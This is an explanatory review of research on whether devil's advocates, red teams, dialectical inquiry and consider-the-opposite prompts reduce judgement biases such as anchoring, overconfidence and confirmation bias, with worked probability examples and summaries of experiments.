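# Do devil's advocates and red teams reduce judgement errors? The evidence on structured debiasing

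## The errors, the remedies and how success is measured

Debiasing is any procedure meant to reduce a bias in the person or group making a judgement. In this literature, a bias is an error that leans in a predictable direction. A kitchen scale that always reads fifty grams heavy has a bias. Random variation in its readings is scatter, which a correction in one direction can't fix. Many organisations try to debias their decisions by building in opposition. They appoint a devil's advocate to attack the favoured plan, have a red team challenge it, or ask the planners themselves to list reasons why they may be wrong. Researchers have studied such procedures for about half a century, and the results vary considerably with the procedure and the measure of success.

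### Three shortcuts and the errors they lead to

Much of this work starts from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people answer hard questions about probability with a few heuristics, or mental shortcuts. They thought these shortcuts were often useful but could mislead, and compared them to judging distance by eye. Distant things usually look hazier than near ones, so haze is a fair clue to distance, but someone who relies on it will overestimate distances when the air is hazy.

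Representativeness is the habit of judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles the typical case. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, Steve is shy, tidy and fond of detail. People who rank his possible occupations go by resemblance and favour librarian, although farmers far outnumber librarians. In another experiment, some participants heard that a set of personality sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others heard the reverse. Both groups gave practically the same probabilities that the people described were engineers. When a sketch carried no useful information (Dick, thirty, married, able, well liked), participants still put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%, whichever mixture they had heard about.

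Availability is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most people say the letter r appears more often at the start of English words than in third place, because *road* is easier to think of than *car*. It is actually more common in third place. Planners similarly gauge the risk of a venture by the difficulties they can imagine, so their estimates leave out dangers that nobody thinks of.

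Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to move toward a number seen earlier. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of United Nations member countries that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen 10 and 45 among people who had seen 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

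Anchoring matters especially for plans, because a plan usually needs several things to go right. If a project has seven independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed is only 48%. People start from the 90% and adjust too little, which Tversky and Kahneman argued makes them too optimistic about whether a plan will succeed or a project will finish on time.

Expertise gives limited protection against judgement errors. People with long training in statistics avoid the crudest mistakes, such as believing that black is due after a run of red at roulette, but their intuitions go wrong on subtler problems in much the same way as other people's. Experience does not reliably correct these errors either. People would have to tally their "90% certain" predictions to discover that only half came true, and almost nobody does. These limits are a large part of the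 case for imposing a procedure from outside.

### The taxi problem

One puzzle shows the size of such an error. A taxi is in a hit-and-run accident at night. Of the city's taxis, 85% are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the taxi was Blue. The court tests the witness in the same conditions and finds that the witness names each colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the taxi was Blue?

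Picture 100 such accidents, with taxis in proportion to their numbers on the road. Fifteen involve Blue taxis, and the witness rightly calls 12 of them Blue. Eighty-five involve Green taxis, and the witness wrongly calls 17 of them Blue. The witness therefore says "Blue" 29 times and is right 12 times:

P(Blue, given that the witness says Blue) = (0.80 × 0.15) / (0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 41%

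The taxi is more likely to be Green, even though the witness said it was Blue. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, reach the same figure, a 41% chance of Blue, with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. They multiply the odds before the testimony (15 to 85) by the strength of the testimony (80 to 20). The most common answer, which is also the median, is 80%. People who give it repeat the witness's reliability and leave out the base rate, the share of Blue taxis in the city. When Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, swapped the colours, the median answer was again 80%. About 36% of her participants ignored the base rate, and only about one in ten came near 41%.

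Bar-Hillel concluded that people ignore the base rate in the taxi problem because they think it irrelevant. The evidence is against haste or trouble with combining two numbers as the explanation, since almost everyone uses the base rate correctly when there is no witness, and answers 15%. She cited an experiment by Lyon and Slovic in which participants chose between written arguments about which facts mattered. Half of them picked the argument that only the witness counts, even though the correct argument was on the same page. The wording of the base rate also matters. Tversky and Kahneman told another group that the two companies were equal in size but that Green taxis had 85% of the accidents. The median answer fell to 60% although the arithmetic was the same, presumably because Green drivers now sounded reckless and the figure seemed to bear on the case. Since people who get the problem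 wrong have mostly seen the fact that would correct them and dismissed it, a critic who merely tells them to be careful may not help much.

### Framing, overconfidence and confirmation bias

Framing occurs when a change in wording changes people's choices. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain; the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain option. A second group read the same choice in terms of deaths, with the certain option described as 400 people dying, and only 22% chose it. University faculty and physicians showed the same reversal.

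Overconfidence means being surer of one's answers than their accuracy warrants. Adams and Oskamp had devised ways of scoring it by the early 1960s, and Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article took its figures on the subject from Alpert, Raiffa and others. The standard test is calibration. When a well-calibrated person gives statements a probability of 80%, about 80% of them turn out to be true. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) reviewed the experiments in *Calibration of Probabilities* and found overconfidence in most tasks. When people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, the true value fell outside them in 20 to 50% of cases. Weather forecasters were an exception. They state probabilities every day and soon learn what happened, but the review left open whether their skill came from this practice, the instructions or the subject matter.

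Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) quotes a description of it by Francis Bacon from 1620. In the classic experiment, from 1960, Peter Wason gave people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to find the rule by proposing triplets of their own. People typically guessed "successive even numbers" and then proposed more successive even numbers. Each one fitted, and if the real rule was "any increasing numbers", nothing they tried could show them their mistake. One early critic, Wetherick, objected that a triplet alone doesn't show why someone proposed it. Somebody who offers 3-5-7 may be trying to rule out even numbers, as a good tester should. The objection limits what the task can show about people's intentions, but testing only triplets that fit one's guess can miss the error whatever the intention.

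Nickerson distinguishes this unwitting bias from the work of an attorney, who builds one side's case on purpose. Most of the remedies require somebody to argue deliberately against people who are building a case unwittingly, in the hope that objections people do not raise by themselves will be heard.

### The remedies

In devil's advocacy, someone has the task of criticising the favoured option and need not propose another. The critic typically looks for inconsistencies, inaccuracies and irrelevancies in the proposal, then either writes a report or, as the University of Udine's *Dialectical Approach* describes, confronts the plan's sponsor in front of the decision-makers. The name comes from the Catholic Church. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* that from 1587 the Church had an official argue against each candidate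 for sainthood, for example by contending that the miracles were fraudulent, while a "God's advocate" argued in favour. The Church abolished the traditional post in 1983, when it streamlined the process. It later invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against her canonisation, and judged his argument irrelevant. Hitchens offered genuine dissent, because he believed what he argued, whereas the old official's dissent was assigned as part of his role.

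Dialectical inquiry goes further than criticism by setting a full counter-plan, built on opposite assumptions, against the original plan in debate. Mason (1969), in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, brought the method to business strategy, arguing that a good planning technique should both expose a plan's hidden assumptions and suggest better ones. In *Assumptional Analysis*, a later paper on the method, Mason shares the credit with the systems theorist C. West Churchman. Richard Cosier raised a doubt in 1981: if the benefit comes from exposing assumptions, a devil's advocate may be able to do that without the work of preparing a second plan. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies of these procedures since Mason's. The experiments among them usually include one or both of two comparison conditions: the expert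 approach, in which decision-makers get a single recommendation without criticism, and the consensus approach, in which a group discusses freely until it agrees.

The failure that these methods are supposed to prevent is best known as groupthink, a name it got from the psychologist Irving Janis. His 1972 book on American foreign-policy fiascos blamed them on close-knit groups that valued agreement so highly that they stopped examining their options. Janis advised such groups to assign someone to be devil's advocate, and the advice spread widely. Macmillan's *Resist Groupthink* teaches students that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry can lead groups to the best decisions, without mentioning that the evidence might be uneven.

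Consider-the-opposite is an instruction to list reasons why one's first judgement may be wrong, and a person can follow it alone. In a premortem, team members imagine that their plan has already failed and write down why. A fixed protocol sets the steps of a decision in advance, so that nobody can skip the awkward ones. One example is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation devised for cold-war analysis. Collins's *Improving deliberation* describes it as a secret ballot with reasons. Members give their opinions anonymously, read one another's, and revise their own over several rounds.

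A red team is a separate group that challenges a plan or an analysis, often from an opponent's point of view. Governments, armies and companies have set up permanent ones. In computer security, a red team instead simulates an attack on a system to find its holes before a real intruder does. That kind of team knows whether it broke in, whereas a team that criticises an invasion plan or an intelligence estimate may never learn whether its objections were sound. Debiasing research concerns teams that challenge plans, and the successes of computer-security teams are not evidence that these work.

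### What counts as success

A procedure can succeed in one sense and fail in another, and much apparent disagreement between studies comes from researchers measuring different things.

The strictest measure is whether the answer is correct. This requires a task with a known solution, such as the taxi problem, or a forecast that can later be checked against events. Researchers on groups often use a hidden profile, a test in which the group can find the best option only by pooling facts that individual members hold separately. In a forecasting experiment by Janet Sniezek, which Collins recounts, groups of five students predicted the next month's sales at a campus store. Sniezek compared each group's error with that of its members' simple average. Groups that listed reasons why sales might come in above or below the estimate cut the error by 1.3%, compared with 0.8% for plain discussion and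 7.5% for groups that picked their best member and submitted that member's figure. The best individuals, left alone, would have cut it by 11.6%. The samples were tiny and the experiment used a single task, but the results illustrate why the baseline matters, since a procedure may beat discussion and still be less accurate than asking the right person.

Judging whether an answer is correct also requires agreement on what counts as correct. Vranas (2000) examines reservations that Gerd Gigerenzer and others have expressed about the whole heuristics programme. One is that some of its "errors" are errors only under a disputed view of what probability means.

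A smaller bias does not always mean more accurate judgement. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the bias is the gap of 20 points between the group that saw 10 and the group that saw 65. If some procedure led both groups to answer 90, the gap would vanish and everyone would be badly wrong. A bias can also reverse. In their 1974 article, Tversky and Kahneman had one group choose extreme values for 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, so that the truth should lie beyond each value only 10% of the time. It lay beyond in 24% of cases, which shows overconfidence. A second group received the same values and estimated the odds directly. They gave an average probability of 34% to events that occurred 26% of the time, so the new way of asking had replaced overconfidence with underconfidence. A study that reported only a shift away from overconfidence would count this as a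 success.

Many experiments on dissent instead measure changes in thinking or discussion. In one, Nemeth and her colleagues had participants write down their thoughts after a deliberation. They counted the thoughts and noted which were the participant's own, which paraphrased somebody else, and whether they favoured one side or weighed both. In another, they counted the solutions people proposed to a management problem. More balanced thinking plausibly helps groups make better decisions, but a group may consider both sides carefully and still choose the worse one.

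The loosest measure is rated quality or satisfaction. Some questions, such as which strategy a company should adopt, have no known correct answer, so judges rate the recommendations or participants report how they felt about the process. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes an experiment of this type, in which people drew up strategies for a company from a written case. Ratings depend partly on the judges' tastes, and participants' feelings about a process may not match its results. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion but had more personal friction, which may make a decision harder to carry out.

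Two statistics make it possible to compare studies that use different scales. An effect size, written d or g, is the difference between two conditions in standard deviations. If scores follow the usual bell curve, d = 0.5 means that the average person in the treated group does better than about 69% of the untreated group. An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one condition divided by its odds in the other. In the disease problem, the odds of choosing the certain option were 72 to 28 in one wording and 22 to 78 in the other. The odds ratio is about 9, although only a little over three times as many people chose that option in the first wording. Odds ratios make differences look larger than the percentages do when the outcome is common.

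## What theory predicts about arguing against a first judgement

Opposition could help a manager who favours a plan in several situations, but it would work differently in each, and a procedure that suits one may do nothing for another. She may know a good reason against the plan but not have thought of it, or she may have dismissed it too easily. Her estimate of the cost may be too low where a colleague's is too high. Or a colleague whose judgement she trusts may dislike the plan, which is a warning even before he explains why.

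### Searching memory for the other side

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, proposed that overconfidence comes partly from how people search their own knowledge. People search memory until they settle on an answer, then review the evidence to decide how sure they are. While searching, they look more for reasons in favour of an answer than for reasons against it. While reviewing, they mostly disregard evidence that contradicts the answer they chose.

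The researchers gave volunteers questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, each person wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer and rated its strength. On average, people produced 18.3 reasons for and 13.4 against. Their confidence rose with the total strength of the reasons for the answer they chose (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). It had zero correlation with the strength of the reasons against that answer, although people had just written those reasons down.

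If people search mainly for reasons that support their first answer, asking them for reasons against it should help, but asking them to think harder should not. In a second experiment, writing one reason against the chosen answer improved calibration. Writing one reason for it had no effect, presumably because people were already thinking of such reasons. However, the instruction to argue against one's own answer is not easy to follow, and eleven of the people told to write contrary reasons wrote only or mostly supporting ones.

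Producing contrary reasons improved people's calibration, but the strength of those reasons had no bearing on their confidence. Koriat and colleagues suggested that having to produce contrary reasons lowers people's confidence in general, but that they still rank their individual answers by the supporting reasons. If so, asking for contrary reasons makes people more cautious without making them much better at telling which of their answers are wrong.

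The prompt also gives a person no new information. Someone who has never heard of a rival product cannot recall it as an objection. The prompt may not help with the taxi problem either, because most people have seen the base rate and think it irrelevant.

### Lazy advocates and careful listeners

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offered a more radical explanation of one-sided reasoning. Their argumentative theory holds that human reasoning evolved mainly for persuading other people and evaluating their arguments. Listeners need to guard against false information, so they check who is speaking and whether the message fits what they already believe. If they don't trust a speaker enough to accept a claim, the speaker has to argue for it. It therefore makes sense for speakers to look only for arguments that support their own side, and for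 listeners to be good at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

Confirmation bias should therefore affect the arguments people produce much more than their assessment of other people's. Mercier and Sperber point to Wason's number task, in which fewer than one participant in ten disproved their own hypothesis, even when instructed to try. More people seem to try, and they give up the hypothesis more readily, when they think it is somebody else's. In another of Wason's puzzles, participants choose which of four cards they must turn over to check a rule. When the rule was an unflattering stereotype about the participants' own group, more than half chose correctly, compared with under 20% of the other participants. People could evidently look for counterexamples when they wanted the rule to be false.

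In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) had 237 people answer five short logic problems online and write an argument for each answer. The participants then saw the problems again, each with an answer and an argument that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their minds. For one problem, the researchers presented the participant's own answer and argument as somebody else's, and a different answer as the participant's own.

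Just under half of the participants did not notice the switch. Of these, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of their arguments for right ones, so they were judging quality to some extent. Correct answers to the switched problem rose from 41% to 62%. Part of that rise comes from the design, because the researchers presented the right answer as the participant's own whenever the participant had been wrong. If people had rejected their own arguments at random at the same overall rate, about 51% would have ended up correct.

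A second experiment, with 174 people, tested whether just having to justify an answer would have the same effect. Participants gave a quick answer, wrote an argument for it and could then revise it. Only 23 of 164 did, and they were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. When participants later saw their own arguments presented as someone else's, those who did not notice rejected 58% of them, again rejecting bad arguments more often than good ones.

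These figures exclude everyone who said they had noticed the switch, and those people had done better on the logic problems. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* offers a sceptical interpretation, that some of the remaining participants were not paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. The result also complicates the use of opposition as a remedy, because about four in ten of the people who had been right rejected their own sound argument once it seemed to come from someone else.

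The psychologist Jonathan Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepted that reasoning may have evolved for argument but replied that people now also use it for solitary reflection and important decisions. Self-criticism could therefore work. Listeners may also judge arguments unfairly. In *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, people rated fallacious arguments on five contested topics, including cannabis and nuclear power. In nine out of ten comparisons, their attitudes predicted their ratings better than measures of their thinking ability did, and they found it harder to see the faults in fallacies that supported their own side.

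Mercier and Sperber's claim that people judge others' arguments well applies only to listeners who want to be well informed, and to groups whose members disagree but share an interest in the truth. Under those conditions, a real opponent should work better than an instruction to criticise oneself. If everyone already agrees, the theory predicts that discussion will only give each member more arguments for the same view.

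### Averaging two estimates

A second opinion can also help even if nobody weighs the arguments, because averaging an overestimate and an underestimate partly cancels their errors. Suppose a project will cost 100, and one person estimates 130 and another 90. Their errors are 30 and 10, so the mean error is 20. The average of their estimates is 110, which is off by only 10.

Now suppose the second person says 120. The average is 125, and its error of 25 is the mean of the two people's errors, 30 and 20. The errors don't cancel because both are in the same direction. Averaging reduces scatter but not a bias that both people share.

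A critic can be badly wrong and still improve a judgement if the two estimates are averaged. If the true value is 100 and the first estimate is 130, any second estimate between 10 and 130 gives an average closer to the truth than 130. But if the first estimate was already right, averaging it with a different one can only make it worse. For example, averaging 100 with a critic's 60 gives 80.

*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) lists averaging among the possible reasons why consider-the-opposite works. A person who has to think of an opposing answer may settle on one between the two. The paper describes an experiment in which people estimated quantities such as the weight of a grand piano, then guessed what someone who disagreed with them would say. Averaging their own estimate with this guess gave more accurate answers than averaging it with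 the guess of an imagined person who agreed. This is to be expected, since an imagined person who agrees is likely to repeat the original error, and averaging does not remove an error that both figures share.

Another proposed explanation is that thinking of alternatives makes people less certain, so they move towards the middle of the scale. This would reduce overconfidence whether or not the person was wrong. Someone who drops from 95% to 70% confidence in a correct answer has become less accurate.

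### Opposition as evidence

An objection can carry information before anyone examines the reasons for it. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose a manager thinks a plan has a 0.7 probability of being good. A colleague, who is free to speak or keep quiet, objects to 20% of good plans and 60% of bad ones. Out of 100 such plans, 70 are good and the colleague objects to 14 of them. The other 30 are bad, and he objects to 18. He therefore objects 32 times, and on 14 of those occasions the plan is good:

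P(good, given an objection) = (0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.30) = 0.14 / 0.32 ≈ 0.44

The objection should move the manager from thinking the plan is probably good to thinking it is slightly more likely to be bad than good. The critic keeps quiet about 56 good plans and 12 bad ones, so if he raises no objection, the probability that the plan is good rises to 56/68, or about 0.82.

Now suppose that people who object get into trouble, so the colleague speaks up about only 5% of good plans and 15% of bad ones. His objection still lowers the probability that the plan is good to 0.44, because he remains three times as likely to object to a bad plan. But he says nothing about most bad plans, so his silence raises the probability only from 0.70 to 0.72. A manager who still reads silence as approval will be much too confident. This is one way to describe the failure Janis called groupthink.

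A devil's advocate who must object to every plan objects to all 70 good ones and all 30 bad ones. The probability that a plan is good is still 70/100 after the objection, so the manager can learn only from the objection's content. If the advocate finds a serious flaw in 60% of bad plans and 20% of good ones, finding one lowers the probability to 0.44, as the colleague's voluntary objection did. But somebody now has to work out whether the flaw is serious. A manager who has no time to do this can still learn from a genuine dissenter's objection but should not be swayed by an advocate's.

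### How opposition could backfire

One danger is that people answer an objection by building up their own case. Mercier and Sperber review experiments in which people spent longer on arguments they disagreed with, mostly looking for counterarguments. In a 1979 experiment by Lord and colleagues, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies of whether it deters crime, which used nearly identical methods but reached opposite conclusions. People rated the study that contradicted their view as much worse. Sometimes readers find so many faults in an opposing argument that they end up holding their original view more strongly. In politics, this is easiest to observe among the best-informed people, who have more material for rebuttals.

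A role-player may be especially likely to trigger this. An advocate who has to say something will sometimes make a weak argument, and the plan's supporters can rebut it and end up with a better-rehearsed case. They may also conclude that the plan has passed a test. In the example above, that conclusion is sound if the advocate searched hard, because a search that usually finds the flaws in bad plans but finds none in this one is evidence in the plan's favour. If the advocate made little effort, finding no flaws is not evidence for the plan, but it can reassure the people in the room just as much.

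Listeners may also discount a speaker who doesn't mean what he says. They are right to ignore the mere fact that a devil's advocate objects, but they may ignore his reasons too. Mercier and Sperber expect a speaker's standing to affect how much effort listeners put into understanding an argument. Mercier and Sperber (2019) add that for a given amount of effort, the verdict should be the same whoever makes the argument, just as a scoundrel's mathematical proof convinces a competent audience. They report an experiment in which equally strong arguments came from highly trusted or highly distrusted sources, and the source did not seem to affect how people evaluated them. If that is right, insincerity does its harm before people evaluate an objection, when they decide whether it is worth thinking about. In *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, De Jong, Jacobsen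 and van Berkel (2025) similarly argue that language models make poor challengers in a live debate because they lack beliefs and social stakes, which makes their arguments feel artificial. They offer no experiment to support this.

The last theory of failure concerns people who argue against themselves. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) argued in *When Debiasing Backfires* that people consider how hard it is to think of objections as well as the objections themselves. Through the availability heuristic, someone who struggles to think of a tenth objection may conclude that few exist, and so that the first judgement was right.

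They tested the idea on hindsight bias, the tendency to feel after an event that one could have predicted it. Participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely the winning side had been to win. People who did not know the result said 48%, and people who knew it said 58%. Those who knew the result and also listed two ways the war could have gone differently said 54%, which was not reliably lower than 58%. Listing ten ways backfired, raising the estimate to 68%. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, Sanna and Schwarz reported that the backfire disappeared when people attributed the difficulty of listing alternatives to their own ignorance of the subject.

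The theory is plausible, but these data are not reliable support for it. Journals have retracted eight of Lawrence Sanna's papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna*. The two hindsight papers are not among them. However, in Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack found that all nine relevant effects from Sanna's papers exceeded one standard deviation, far more than is typical of such research. Norbert Schwarz, a co-author of both hindsight papers, replied that he had not been present when Sanna ran the experiments but saw no reason to think the pattern would fail to replicate, since it matched many other studies. He added that the theory predicts the direction of the effect but not its size.

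The other studies are also disputed. Weingarten and Hutchinson's *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (2017) covered 142 papers on the general finding that people who list many examples of something judge it less common or less true than people who list a few. Schimmack argued in *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) that selective publication alone could explain the significant results. Groncki and colleagues (2021) ran four studies, including a 661-participant repeat of the original 1991 experiment. In three of the four, participants found the task harder, as intended, but the researchers found no evidence that this changed how participants rated their own confidence or assertiveness.

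*Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) tested a further assumption, that alternatives become harder to explain once people know what happened. This assumption also did poorly. Among 112 online workers and 166 students, knowing the result of a psychology study did not reliably make the opposite result harder to explain.

### Where the predictions conflict

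Theories make different predictions about how many objections a person should look for. If errors come from a one-sided search, finding more objections should increase correction, but if people take difficulty finding objections as a sign that they were right, correction should reverse once the easy ones run out. Koriat and colleagues' exercise cannot settle this, because people gave only about three reasons per question, for and against combined. An experiment to test it would have to push people to give eight or ten.

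The theories also differ on whether the critic needs to be another person. Argumentative theory implies that the same objection should help more when it comes from someone else. The averaging account implies that one person can get much of the benefit alone by making a second estimate with different errors, and that two people with the same training and the same spreadsheet may gain very little from each other.

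Researchers can test whether sincerity matters by keeping the words of an objection the same and changing only whether listeners believe the speaker means it. The Bayesian example implies that a sincere objection should count for more than an assigned one when listeners cannot check the reasons, and that the gap should shrink when they can. If assigned dissent provokes listeners into defending themselves, they should also come away from it with more arguments for their original view.

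All of these tests need some questions that people usually get right, because a procedure that merely makes everyone more cautious will look successful on hard questions, where people are overconfident. On easy questions, it will lead them to give up answers they were right to trust.

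## Experiments on individuals who argue against their own judgement

The simplest way to test self-criticism is a quiz with known answers, because researchers can compare people's confidence with their scores. Koriat and colleagues used questions ranging from ones that only about a third of people had answered correctly in an earlier study to ones that nearly everybody had got right. Each volunteer first answered ten questions, giving a probability between 50% and 100% that the chosen answer was correct. They then answered ten more, listing reasons for and against the possible answers before choosing, which took about three minutes a question.

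In the ordinary task, the 68 people with usable answers were 72.0% sure on average and right 62.9% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9.1 percentage points. When they listed reasons, they were 69.7% sure and right 66.9% of the time, which cut the overconfidence to 2.8 points. Most of the improvement came from more correct answers rather than lower confidence. But the rise in correct answers was small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment is not good evidence that listing reasons makes people more accurate. Most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers to which people gave a probability of 90% or more.

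Koriat and colleagues also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who picks answers at random and always says 50% scores 0.25. In the ordinary task the volunteers scored 0.246, hardly better than that, although they obviously knew something about many of the questions. Listing reasons brought the score down to 0.209. The score has three parts:

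Brier score = p(1 − p) + calibration − resolution

Here p is the share of answers that were right. Calibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of right answers at that probability, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well a person's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, so higher is better. The score went from 0.233 + 0.022 − 0.009 to 0.221 + 0.005 − 0.018, with small differences from rounding. Only the change in calibration was statistically reliable. Resolution doubled, but it started so low and varied so much that the increase could have been due to chance.

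Everyone did the ordinary task first, so the gain could have come from practice. A second experiment tested for a practice effect, but people did not improve over successive sets of ordinary questions. In that experiment, one group wrote a reason for their answer, another wrote a reason against it, and a third wrote one of each.

| Task | People | Overconfidence without reasons (points) | Overconfidence with reasons (points) |
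|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers, before choosing | 68 | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| One reason against the chosen answer | 55 | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| One reason for the chosen answer | 66 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| One reason for and one against | 68 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Giving one contrary reason reliably improved the calibration score, from 0.015 to 0.009, but the fall in overconfidence from 7.4 to 5.2 points could be due to chance. The result is much weaker than the first experiment's, and this procedure most resembles a quick prompt in a meeting.

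Writing one reason on each side did not reliably help, which surprised Koriat and colleagues. They wondered whether people had to argue before committing themselves, so they had another 44 people write a reason for each answer before choosing one. That group did not improve either. When people wrote both kinds of reason, the contrary one was often only a small doubt about the supporting one or a qualification of it. This matters for lists of pros and cons, where people can write down the case they already believe and then add a minor objection.

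Later research on overconfidence has largely accepted the explanation that people seek or overweight evidence for the answer they favour. *Known Unknowns* (2015) applies it to the Iraq war. The Bush administration promoted the hypothesis that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction, and observers may have looked for evidence that fitted it. But that kind of judgement is very different from answering a quiz about the Sabines, and the prompt may not work as well when people have a stake in the answer. Researchers asked lawyers to predict whether they would achieve their own goals in a case, and asked some of them to also give reasons why they might not. Giving reasons did not improve the lawyers' calibration.

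### "Consider the opposite" and "be fair"

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared a general reminder to be careful with a more specific instruction. They returned to the death-penalty studies, in which supporters and opponents each found fault with whichever study contradicted them. They told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves, as they read, whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

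A companion experiment used impressions of personality. People trying to find out whether a stranger is an extrovert tend to ask questions that an extrovert would answer well, such as what the stranger enjoys about parties, which leave little chance to seem like anything else. Over the two experiments, with 150 participants, Lord and colleagues found that considering the opposite corrected the bias more than the appeal to fairness did. Replacing the instruction with materials that made the opposite possibility stand out also worked better than the appeal to fairness.

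The comparison with "be fair" addresses the worry that participants guess what the researcher wants and supply it. Telling people to be unbiased reveals the researcher's aim more plainly than asking how they would have treated the opposite result, yet it had less effect. This is probably because people already think they are being fair, so the instruction gives them nothing to do differently, while the question about the opposite result gives them a comparison to make.

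Earlier research on hindsight bias had similar results. As Koriat and colleagues recount, Baruch Fischhoff found in 1977 that neither urging people to work harder nor warning them about the bias reduced it. But the bias fell greatly when people wrote briefly about how they would have explained the event that did not happen.

Lord and colleagues measured even-handedness, so neither experiment could show that people judged more accurately. Someone who is equally suspicious of a good study and a bad one is even-handed but misjudges the evidence.

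Hirt and Markman (1995) tested whether people have to consider the opposite outcome to reduce bias, or whether another alternative would do. Participants explained one or two hypothetical outcomes of an event, then judged how likely the outcomes were. Explaining two outcomes reduced the bias even when the second was not the opposite of the first, as long as it was plausible. On this account, if someone has explained why one football team will win the league, explaining how another team might win should help about as much as explaining how the favourite could lose, because imagining one alternative leads people to imagine others. This is useful for real decisions, since most plans can turn out in more than two ways and "the opposite" of a merger or a new drug is hard to define.

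These prompts have since become standard. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024) found that generating counterarguments was the most common thinking strategy in the training experiments they reviewed. Their review covers 32 studies of debiasing procedures that work on the decision-maker's own thinking. Of these, 23 were laboratory studies and five were field studies, and only two involved groups. The review included only published studies from journals of above-average influence, so it probably missed many studies in which debiasing failed. Axt and To suggest requiring parole board members to give reasons for the opposite decision, but their survey lists no study that had used the method to reduce discrimination between social groups.

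### Arguing against a number

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested whether arguing against a figure supplied by someone else reduces anchoring. Professional car valuers estimated the value of a used car after hearing a suggested price that was either high or low. Their estimates shifted towards the suggested price, but less so when they first had to list arguments against it. The researchers' explanation is that people think of facts that agree with a number they are given, and arguing against it brings other facts to mind. A high price, for example, makes an expert think of the sound engine, and arguing against that price reminds them of the dent in the door.

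In a follow-up experiment, the effects of anchoring and of considering the opposite were additive, meaning that each moved the estimate by the same amount regardless of the other. If that holds generally, the prompt to consider the opposite leaves the anchor's effect in place and shifts the estimate in the other direction, by an amount that may be too small or, in principle, too large.

*The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (Wong, 2024) reports a larger test, which recruited people in Britain who had evaluated suppliers at work for an average of 6.6 years. They rated a fictional company, Tokyo Figure Limited, from 1 to 9 on cost, quality, service and delivery, and estimated the chance that they would use it again. Everybody saw the same facts about its current performance. Only its cost score from a year before differed, which was 8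 for some people and 2 for others. Some participants first had to give two reasons why that old score was too high (if it was 8) or too low (if it was 2). The analysis covered 406 people in six groups, four of which are relevant to the effect of giving these reasons.

| Rating | Old score 8, no prompt | Old score 8, prompt | Old score 2, no prompt | Old score 2, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 6.21 | 5.75 | 4.58 | 4.76 |
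| Quality | 6.21 | 5.75 | 5.41 | 5.78 |
| Service | 5.30 | 5.09 | 4.54 | 4.81 |
| Delivery | 6.22 | 6.10 | 5.74 | 6.10 |
| Chance of using the supplier again | 73.5% | 68.2% | 60.1% | 65.9% |

(One sentence in the paper gives the two cost ratings for the old score of 2 in reverse order; its other figures make the right order clear.)

The old score had a strong effect, even on qualities unrelated to cost. After the high score, the prompt significantly lowered the cost rating, the quality rating and the chance of using the supplier again, by about 0.3 standard deviations each. After the low score, the prompt had no significant effect. Wong concluded that the prompt works against a high anchor but not a low one.

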